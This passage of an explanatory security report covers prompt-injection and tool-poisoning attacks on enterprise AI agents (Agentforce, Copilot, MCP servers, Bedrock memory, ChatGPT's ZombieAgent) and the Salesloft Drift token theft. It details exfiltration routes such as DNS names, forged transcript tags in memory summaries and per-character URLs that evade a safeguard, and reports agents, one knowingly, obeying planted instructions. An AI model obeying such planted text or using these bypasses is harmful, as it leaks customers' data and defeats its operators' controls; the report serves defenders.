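On 24 September 2026 Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, another attack through the lead form, which showed that data could still leak through web addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack evaded the Trusted URLs control by using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in DNS, and the lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If that name begins with a customer's name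 and the value of a deal, the owner receives both, even if no page ever loads.

In its text, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts, contacts and more. The flaws also let an attacker post phishing messages to a company's Slack workspace through Agentforce, as 三村 reported in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (2026). Employees would have reason to trust these messages because they came from their company's agent. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

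Noma, Capsule and Zenity attacked Agentforce through the same kind of form within about a year. Each time, Salesforce fixed the route through which data could leak, but the agent still received text that strangers submitted through the form.

### Why customer-facing agents are exposed by design

A company can't easily close the form. Vanessa Tabbert, who helps run sales development at Salesforce, said that tens of thousands of people fill in a form on the company's website every day and that it could never hire enough staff to follow up with them all. Salesforce uses its own sales agent to follow up, and the agent has a separate account and permissions.

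An agent that answers public inquiries needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta: it reads messages from strangers, looks up records to answer them and sends replies. Sharbat advises builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That works for an internal assistant, but a sales agent must also respond to new customers, whose addresses builders can't list in advance.

A company has more choice over what the agent can access. An agent that answers one enquiry rarely needs every lead in the database, but the agent in PipeLeak could retrieve leads in bulk.

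### Soft and hard boundaries

In 2025, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury divided the defences into "soft" and "hard" boundaries in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. Soft boundaries rely on a model, and include training it to refuse, giving it system instructions to refuse, or screening incoming text with a classifier. Hard boundaries use ordinary software to make an action impossible. Microsoft draws a similar distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences.

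Bargury argues that hard and soft boundaries fail differently. An attacker gets past a hard boundary through a software bug, which engineers can fix. A soft boundary usually works, but some wording will always get past it, even when the model is working as intended, and an attacker can keep trying until they find that wording.

Bargury illustrates a hard boundary with an earlier investigation of Microsoft Copilot, in which Zenity found that text Copilot retrieved from company files could make it start a web search. Microsoft could have given the retrieval to an agent with no web search tool, so that no wording in a file could start a search. In ShareLeak, the same boundary would mean that the agent reading the comments could not send email.

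Bargury also pointed to Salesforce's Einstein assistant, which displayed CRM records in a fixed panel without passing them back to the model. Bargury wrote that instructions hidden in a record would therefore never reach the model until someone found a bypass. At the Black Hat security conference that August, Bargury showed Einstein following instructions that had been planted in CRM records through a form on the victim's website. When an employee asked about recent cases, the assistant changed every customer's email address to one on the attacker's domain, so future correspondence would have passed through the attacker's servers. Salesforce had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

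The Trusted URLs list was also a hard boundary, but it was bypassed through DNS. Microsoft built another such limit into Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email without approval only to its own user's inbox. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that these messages could contain images from outside servers, so opening one leaked data through the browser, an older route that the email rule had left open.

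Hard boundaries also make agents less useful. Bargury compares imposing one to removing an organ as a precaution, and says vendors have dropped several under pressure to win customers. Anthropic, for example, was at first reluctant to let its Claude models browse the web. Soft boundaries are easier to add because they don't require full knowledge of every system the agent touches. Bargury concedes that their test scores are improving. Zenity has since recommended using both, with hard boundaries first.

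Capsule's own product falls mostly on the soft side. Small language models evaluate each tool call before it runs and can block it. This would catch some emails that a list of web addresses would miss, but it still relies on a model's judgement. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, which sells a different kind of monitoring, told VentureBeat that analysing intent sometimes works but cannot always work. Human confirmation is hard to classify because software can stop an agent from sending an email without approval, but the protection then depends on whether the person reads the email.

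### Demonstrations recorded as thefts

Only researchers are known to have extracted data through these forms and inboxes. Noma used its own server, Zenity's first Copilot Studio attack ran on a replica, and the accounts of ShareLeak and PipeLeak describe Capsule's tests. Microsoft lists ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". Capsule Security (2026) announced the flaws on the same day as its product launch and $7 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to present them as urgent.

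Some records nevertheless treat the tests as thefts. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official views. Its AI-generated text states that the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and classifies them as realised harm. A count of thefts based on such entries would include Capsule's experiments. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) is more careful and reports only that attackers could have used the flaws.

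Claw Times made a different mistake when it reported that Microsoft's January patch for ShareLeak had failed. The VentureBeat article it relied on describes data exfiltration during Capsule's testing but mentions no successful attack after the patch.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. VentureBeat advised companies to search their records from 24 November, when Capsule found ShareLeak, to 15 January, when Microsoft fixed it. But the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it, and an email that the agent sent with its own Outlook tool could look like routine correspondence in the logs.

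## Malicious tool servers and altered agent memory

Someone who runs a tool server for an agent can write into the agent's context through the tool descriptions. This is more direct than filling in a web form and waiting for an agent to read the entry. Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory that affect conversations days or weeks later.

### Instructions in a tool's description

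Suppose the furniture shop connects its support agent to a courier's MCP server, which offers a parcel-tracking tool. The harness puts the tool's name and description in the context before the model reads a ticket, even if the ticket isn't about parcels. If the description includes an instruction to copy customers' addresses somewhere, the model reads that too. The employee usually sees only the tool's name or a short summary.

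A tool description can also carry more authority than a ticket. OpenAI ranks the description with the developer's instructions, such as the shop's own, and ranks the ticket lower, as a tool result.

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). It gave Cursor, a coding agent, a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to read a private key and a settings file and pass their contents to the tool in an extra field. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor followed the instruction. It asked the user to confirm the call first, but the confirmation box hid most of the data Cursor was about to send.

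### A finance assistant that reported to an outsider

Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* applies the idea to a whole department. The demonstration uses Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running companies' agents in Amazon's cloud. An AgentCore gateway is a shared registry where many agents can find tools. In the scenario, an insider adds a server to the finance department's gateway and names it as though it belonged to Salesforce.

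The agents on the gateway look up the available tools while they run, so the insider's tool reached all of them without anyone editing or redeploying an agent. One of these agents was the chief financial officer's personal assistant, which could read Salesforce records and run code. Only someone logged in as the CFO could start it.

The CFO asked the assistant to write the board a summary of revenue and expected sales. The assistant fetched the sales records, analysed them and wrote the summary. It then called the insider's tool, because the tool's description contained an instruction to use it at the end of every exchange. The tool took the CFO's request and the assistant's answer as inputs and sent both to the insider's cloud storage.

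The login controlled who could question the assistant, but not which servers received the answers. The insider didn't need access to the sales records because the assistant had it. A malicious server supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta by itself, since its description is untrusted content and any call to it can carry data out. The third part is present whenever the agent holds private data.

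Zenity, which sells security products for agents, gives no figure for how often the attack worked.

### How a server can change after approval

A review of the insider's server might have caught the instruction, but a review covers only what the server offers at the time. The harness fetches the server's tool list again in later sessions, and the server's owner can change that list whenever they like. Checking the company's own code won't reveal the change, because that code stays the same.

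Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated that a malicious server can change a tool's description after the user approves it. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description was harmless at approval, but the next time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions on how to use the WhatsApp tool.

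When the user later sent a WhatsApp message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added any chat history it had already loaded. The data left through WhatsApp and the agent never called the fact tool, so its log showed only a trusted tool in use. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its box appeared to contain only the word "Hi" because the chat history was on the same line, so far to the right that the user would have had to scroll to see it.

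The researchers also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. This worked but was harder. They suggested that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, which fits OpenAI's ranking.

A malicious change to a tool's definition after approval is called a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, attributes the problem to the protocol's lack of any integrity check on tool definitions, and notes that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

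Microsoft (2026) describes how a rug pull could affect a company that had approved a server for production. A finance team's agent uses an outside server to check the bank details on invoices. An update to the server keeps the tool's name but adds an instruction to its description. The agent then collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary in its next request to the server. The analyst receives a normal answer, and each of the agent's actions is within its permissions. Microsoft says such techniques were observed against enterprise agents in 2026, but it does not name a victim.

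There is little other evidence of real attacks. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the published code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no openly poisoned descriptions. The scanner could have missed disguised instructions. It also read code without contacting running servers, so it could have missed a server that changed its descriptions later.

Legitimate servers change so often that a hostile change would be hard to notice. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6 percent had changed details such as their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In a separate measurement, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. The registry doesn't record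 versions of tool definitions.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in 12 configurations, nearly all of which were popular agent frameworks. Each test gave the agent an ordinary task, working tools and a malicious server. Across 45 attack scenarios run in July 2026, attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of completed tests. The success rate ranged from 0.4 percent against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro.

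An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker, such as reading the planted secret file or addressing the attacker's server. The secret reached that server in only 12 percent of successful attacks. That figure understates the danger, because many of the malicious tools were dummies that recorded the call without forwarding any data.

The choice of framework made little difference. None of them inspected descriptions for suspicious instructions, and attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 percent of the time on nine of them. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios where the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool.

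Choosing a resistant model helps much more. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten tests, although in four of them it identified the prompt injection and carried it out anyway. The researchers tested every model with the same scenarios, so an attacker who tailored the wording to one model might do better. They filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all five.

### From a web page into long-term memory

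In Zenity's scenario, the insider then leaves and the company revokes their access, but the malicious server is still running and the gateway still lists it. The former employee updates the tool, then visits the company's public website, where an agent records requests for product demonstrations in Salesforce. This agent also uses the finance gateway.

The attacker questions the agent to learn what tools it has. The updated tool then returns a result containing instructions, which the agent saves in its long-term memory. From then on, the agent encrypts each new lead with the attacker's key before storing it in Salesforce, so the company can't read it. The tool's description also makes the agent send the attacker a copy of each lead.

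An agent's long-term memory consists of notes or summaries that the software saves and adds to the context in later sessions. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how an outsider can write to that memory without running a server or having an account.

Unit 42 built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and turned on the service's memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarizes the conversation. Bedrock adds the summary to the system instructions for that user's later sessions and can keep it for up to 365 days.

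In the demonstration, the attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a national parks guide. The page contains hidden instructions, but the assistant answers the user's question normally because the instructions target the model that will write the summary.

That model receives a transcript of the session, including the text of the page, between two tags that mark the start and end of the conversation. The hidden text included a forged end tag, followed by the attacker's instructions, a forged start tag and an invented exchange. The instructions therefore seemed to be outside the conversation, where the model's own directions would normally appear. The model copied them into the summary under a made-up heading.

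Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. By then, the attacker's text, which had first appeared in a tool result, had become part of the system instructions. The assistant made the booking, then used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server in a web address.

Revoking credentials would not have stopped this attack. The attacker never had any, and if the company had replaced the assistant's credentials, the next session would have loaded the same summary and used the new ones. In Zenity's scenario, the encryption instruction would stay in memory even if the company disconnected the malicious server. If an attacker writes to memory directly with stolen cloud credentials, cancelling them prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. The company has to find the altered entries and delete them.

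Amazon told Unit 42 that its Guardrails feature, which can filter out prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 had left the feature off and agreed that Amazon's built-in protections could mitigate this attack. But such a filter can miss attacks, so different wording might still get through.

### ZombieAgent and the order of operations

On 8 January 2026 the security company Radware (2026) announced an attack on ChatGPT that got around a safeguard separating memory from outside data. ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail and remember things about its user. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connected service, and from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

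Radware put its instructions in a file instead. When the user shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules in memory. The first was to look for an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sent a message, and do what the email asked. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening an email and then using its memory, but not from reading its memory and then opening an email. The web addresses came from the email, so the ban on addresses from memory didn't apply. The attacker could presumably also change the task by sending another email with the same subject.

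OpenAI had also prevented ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Radware got around this by supplying a complete address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the addresses in order, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

### Success rates and real use

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hostile document could plant a false memory that would later change an agent's actions. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 91.5 percent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent. The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and began new sessions. When the user asked about a related subject, the software retrieved the false memory at least 94 percent of the time, and the models acted on retrieved false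 memories in 60 to 89 percent of cases. Both rates were much lower for unrelated requests.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models more than others. One optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories from 81 percent to 2.5 percent, but the rate rose to 37.5 percent when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. The same warning kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against both the original and adapted attacks.

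Companies already use a mild form of memory poisoning for marketing rather than theft. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft observed attempts to alter memory, and their success varied between assistants.

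### Pinned descriptions and approved tools

Invariant Labs recommended pinning as a defence against rug pulls. When a company approves a tool, its software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description. If the hash later changes, the software blocks the tool until someone reviews it. Pinning is a hard boundary and would have stopped both the WhatsApp attack and Microsoft's invoice example.

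Pinning would not have protected Zenity's CFO, because the insider's tool description was malicious from the start. Pinning also doesn't cover a tool's results, which normally change from call to call, and the encryption instruction in Zenity's later attack arrived in a result.

Pinning only a server's version number is weaker still. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers over a period of weeks. The results from seven tools changed, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The changes may have been innocent, but a version check would not have detected them.

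Frequent updates make any form of pinning laborious. In the set of servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6 percent of the original tools by the latest versions. A team that has to review one harmless change after another may start approving changes without reading them. Automated scanning can do only part of this review. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2 percent of harmless descriptions.

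An approved list limits which servers and tools an agent can use. Zenity Labs suggests enforcing it at the gateway, where software can remove unapproved tools before their descriptions reach the model. This would have stopped the insider's server, unless the insider could also edit the approved list, but it doesn't protect against an approved server that later becomes malicious.

Giving each agent a shorter list would reduce the damage in that case. Zenity's website agent existed to record demonstration requests, so it had little reason to be on a gateway built for finance staff. The WhatsApp attack likewise depended on one agent being connected to both servers. If the fact tool had belonged to a different agent, its description could not have affected WhatsApp messages.

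### Separated memory

Unit 42 gave each user of its travel assistant a separate memory, so the attack affected only the user who shared the link. Zenity warns that agents with a shared memory can spread a poisoned entry to every user. Amazon publishes guidance on dividing AgentCore's memory but, according to Zenity, does not enforce it. Dividing memory by user limits how far an attack spreads but does not keep hostile text out.

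To keep attackers from altering an agent's memory, a company has to control what the agent saves after reading outside material. *MemPoison* (2026) found that memories created from tool results or other agents' messages corrupted later behaviour more often than those created from a user's own input. Saving nothing from any session in which the agent has read outside text would be the simplest rule, but it would leave the furniture shop's agent with almost no memories, because that agent reads a customer's ticket in almost every session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a more general form of this conflict, in which saving and retrieving memories freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

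As a compromise, a company can store short, separate facts instead of whole passages, a method *MemPoison* found comparatively robust. Some products also let users inspect and delete what the assistant has saved, but this helps only if users check. In Unit 42's demonstration, the user had no reason to check because the assistant answered the question and booked the trip correctly.

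## The Salesloft Drift theft, in which stolen tokens needed no prompt injection

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to export business records from many companies. The tokens connected Drift, a sales chat agent, to its customers' systems, so the thieves did not need to deceive a model. The known attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, by contrast, were researchers' demonstrations that all depended on a model following hostile text.

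Drift chats with visitors to a company's website and turns the conversations into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams and had acquired Drift the year before the theft, according to The Record. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. Drift needed access to each customer's Salesforce account to record such conversations, and it stored the tokens for that access on its own systems.

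### From a code repository to customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and published Mandiant's main findings in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes them. Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

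In the last step of the theft, the thieves could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, according to Google analyst Tyler McLellan in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. CyberScoop later reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account. A cloud key left in the source code might explain how they moved from GitHub to Amazon's cloud, but Salesloft did not mention such a key in its published findings.

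From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

### Why a token works without a password

Suppose the furniture shop adds Drift to its website. An administrator signs in to Salesforce with a password and a code from a phone, and approves Drift's access. From then on, Salesforce checks only Drift's access token. It doesn't ask for the password or the phone code again, because Drift's software runs with nobody there to type them.

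Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, so a thief could use them from another computer unless the customer had set up further checks. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025) describes another campaign, in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious app. The app's token bypassed multi-factor login, password resets and login monitoring, and the app's activity could look trustworthy because Salesforce had issued the token. A token stolen from a legitimate app gives a thief the same advantages.

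Access tokens usually expire quickly, often within hours. Salesforce also gives an app a refresh token, which the app exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the administrator doesn't have to sign in again. A refresh token may last for months, or until someone revokes it. The thieves had both kinds. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, notes that this gave them persistent access with no further authentication. Shortening the life of the access tokens alone would have done little to stop the thieves, because they could keep getting new ones.

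### Three minutes to export Cloudflare's support cases

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed log of the theft from its Salesforce account. The thieves first logged in on the night of 12 August and listed the types of record in it. Over the next two days they examined the structure of support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. They then did nothing for almost 48 hours.

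On 16 August the thieves returned to count the cases. The next day they ran a bulk export from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18. Twenty-four seconds later they deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. They had taken the text of Cloudflare's support cases but no attachments.

These requests resembled normal integration traffic. Programs connected to a sales database often count records, read their structure and copy them in bulk, and these requests came through a connection that Cloudflare had approved. Some carried the default labels of common programming tools. The data also went straight from Salesforce to the thieves' rented servers, so firewalls and security software on the victims' computers could not inspect it.

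A few details did look suspicious. The requests came from hosting companies and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Darktrace, the security company where Foulger works, saw an account at one customer log in from an unfamiliar address while its user was active somewhere else. At another customer, the login, export request and deletion all happened within one minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm. Darktrace sells automatic responses, so it benefits from showing that human confirmation is too slow, but a person probably could not have reviewed the alert in time.

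### The search for more credentials

Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After each export, the thieves searched the records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Such a search is easy to automate. Amazon's long-term key identifiers begin with AKIA, and the free program TruffleHog finds many kinds of key by format.

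Credentials end up in business records because people paste them there when something breaks. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to include keys in support requests, but it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The customers who had sent those tokens may never have heard of Salesloft and had no chance to review its security.

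Early in the campaign, on 9 August, the thieves tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. They entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account three days later. Cloudflare couldn't tell where the thieves had got the token, but suggested another Drift customer as one possible source.

There is little evidence that the search led to further break-ins. According to CyberScoop, Mandiant's investigations had not found anyone using the stolen credentials as of 26 August. The thieves could still use them later, because a key found in an old ticket works until someone cancels it.

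The law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* advises clients to keep secrets out of ordinary support channels or encrypt them separately. Google recommended that victims run TruffleHog on their own records. A company can also do that before a theft and delete the keys it finds.

### What credential sprawl consists of

The Drift theft involved all five parts of credential sprawl: the number of credentials, how long each one lasts, how much each can access, how many copies exist, and whether each has an owner who can revoke it.

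Drift held tokens for hundreds of companies, and the refresh tokens kept access open until someone revoked it. Cloudflare used Drift to talk to website visitors, but its token could read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Those cases contained copies of customers' keys, which the customers had probably forgotten were there. Salesloft held much of the power to revoke access, even though the data at risk belonged to other companies.

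Joshua Wright, of the security company Counter Hack, uses the term "authorization sprawl" for a closely related problem, in which attackers use legitimate access tokens to move between a company's systems (Krebs on Security, 2025). They often escape notice because they stay within the access the user already has.

Having too many credentials is a bigger problem when companies don't know what they have. Microsoft (2026) says companies often create Salesforce apps for a single use and rarely remove them, so the apps keep their permissions. Some employees connect apps themselves, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* points out that a security team can't manage tokens for connections it can't see. Okta sells tools for finding such connections.

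### Counts of leaked secrets

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed count of leaked credentials. The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub and found 28.65 million new keys, passwords and other secrets there in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Developers also submitted about 43 percent more code changes, or commits, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

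Secrets for AI services rose by 81 percent to 1,275,105. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put a key directly in the file.

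Coding agents may have made leaked secrets more common for a while. Commits written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2 percent in 2025, against 1.5 percent for all public commits. By December the rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without Claude Code. GitGuardian gives a monthly peak of 31 per 1,000, or 3.1 percent, which can't be right if the average for the year was 3.2 percent, but both figures suggest that the rate was at one time about double the norm.

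In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked. Anyone who had found one of those in public code could have used it for about four years. Of the problems flagged by GitGuardian's product for managing machine credentials, 60.4 percent were secrets older than their intended lifetime, and 15.6 percent were duplicates.

The Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through shared code packages and collected secrets from infected computers. GitGuardian analysed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so replacing a key is more reliable than hunting for every copy. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which several developers may share.

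Even a small leak can be serious if the credential gives broad access. Early in 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation, and another set of credentials gave full control of a financial start-up's server cluster. Cloud roles with excessive permissions carry the same risk even when nobody stores a key.

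GitGuardian reports that about 28 percent of leak incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. These leaks were 13 percentage points more likely to be critical than those found only in code. People tend to share credentials there during urgent repairs, much as Cloudflare's customers did in their support cases.

### Counts of machine identities

Other surveys count machine identities, which include service accounts, keys, certificates and agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders, reports 109 machine identities for every human one. TechRadar's *AI agents are fuelling an identity and security crisis for organizations* cites a ratio of 82 to 1 from Rubrik, which sells data protection and recovery software. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*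 reports that nearly half of organisations in a survey by ManageEngine, which makes identity management software, put their ratio above 100 to 1.

All three companies sell products to people worried by these numbers. The ratios are weak evidence about agents in particular, and they are a poor measure of risk because a thousand certificates that each expire in a day may be safer than one administrator's key that never expires.

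Only 12 percent of ManageEngine's respondents had automated the creation, renewal and removal of machine identities. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that most organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access or when they would lose that access.

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed more than 500 security professionals in 2026. It found that 74 percent of organisations already used AI agents or automations that need credentials, and that 76 percent had seen growth in non-human identities (NHIs). Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, wrongly presents the second figure as the size of that growth.

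### Revocation and the spread to mailboxes

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Many customers still didn't know about the attacks. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift, but Krebs on Security points out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare did not hear that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the thieves had exported its cases.

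Salesloft at first believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found that the Drift Email integration had exposed one of its email accounts, although its Salesforce data was unaffected.

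The attackers also stole tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security. Google told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The Hacker News reported that Salesloft handled the OAuth connections, but that customers who had connected a service with an API key had to replace the key themselves.

Revoking Drift's tokens prevented further exports but did not disable keys in the data the thieves already had. Someone had to find each key and cancel it with the service that issued it. Cloudflare could do this quickly for its own 104 tokens, but a customer who had pasted an Amazon key into a support case first had to learn of the theft and remember sharing the key.

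### The stolen token that failed at Okta

Okta also used Drift, and the thieves tried to use Okta's stolen token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how they failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved network addresses. The same thieves succeeded with the same kind of token against other Drift customers, which is useful evidence that this setting changed the result.

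Other customers could have done the same. Salesloft had published the addresses that Drift used, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), and Salesforce supports the restriction. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that few companies set up such restrictions because the work is manual and requires help from every supplier. Some services don't offer them.

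Okta also recommends tying each token to the software that requested it. Under a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the software signs each request with a private key, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it.

Neither method is certain to stop an intruder who controls the supplier's systems. The thieves had been inside Drift's cloud environment, where they might have been able to send requests from an approved address or copy a private key. Okta claims only that such controls make an attack harder and give defenders more time. Credential brokers, which keep tokens out of an agent's reach, may also fail to stop a thief who breaks into the broker.

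### Disputed numbers and attribution

Nobody has published a firm count of the victims. Google's figure of more than 700 counts potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed being affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). They included the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which lost business contacts and support case details, as RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* reported.

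Later accounts often drop Google's qualification. For example, Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the attackers compromised the Salesforce accounts of over 700 organisations. The true number could be lower, since the thieves targeted at least one company, Okta, and got nothing.

The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed a larger theft of 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025). Google had already published a similar count of companies, so the match does little to support the group's claim.

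Google attributes the theft to a group it calls UNC6395 and said at the time that it had no compelling evidence linking the group to any other. People on a Telegram channel repeatedly claimed responsibility, but Google's Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security that they seemed to know only what was already public. The FBI also treats UNC6395 as separate from the group behind the phone calls. Some victims of those calls received extortion demands in the name of ShinyHunters. In July 2026, Microsoft grouped both campaigns with activity whose methods are "commonly associated with ShinyHunters", but similar methods do not establish who carried out the Drift theft.

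### Whether this was an AI failure

Many news reports called Drift an AI agent, but the theft could also be described as an ordinary supply-chain breach, in which thieves reach many companies through a shared supplier. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said that no weakness in Drift had caused the theft. The thieves went directly to Salesforce, so they did not have to manipulate the chat agent. Neither a model that resisted every injected instruction nor a rule requiring approval before the agent sent an email would have made a difference.

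Similar thefts have since involved other kinds of supplier. In late 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing relationships with existing customers, exposing more than 200 organisations, according to Okta. In June 2026, attackers did the same to Klue, a market intelligence company, exposing its customers' sales data. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names the security companies Huntress and Tanium among those customers. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five security companies confirmed they were affected.

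The objection is right about how the thieves got in, but Drift's work as an agent helps explain why Salesloft had so many tokens to steal. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes a product with dozens of AI agents for tasks such as researching companies and identifying buyers. Such agents become more useful as customers connect more data, and the supplier holds a credential for each connection. Older sales software also needs connections, so this is a difference of degree. Agents may still make a theft more damaging, because they can use free text such as emails and support cases, where people leave passwords and keys.

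Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers have also been stealing access tokens for AI services in order to run models at the victims' expense.

A company deploying an agent can't secure its supplier's GitHub account, but it can often limit what the supplier's token can do. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. A token that could only create leads and look up a few details about a visitor's company would probably have been enough, and the thieves could not have used it to export the support cases.

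## How one agent's permissions exposed every agent in an AWS account

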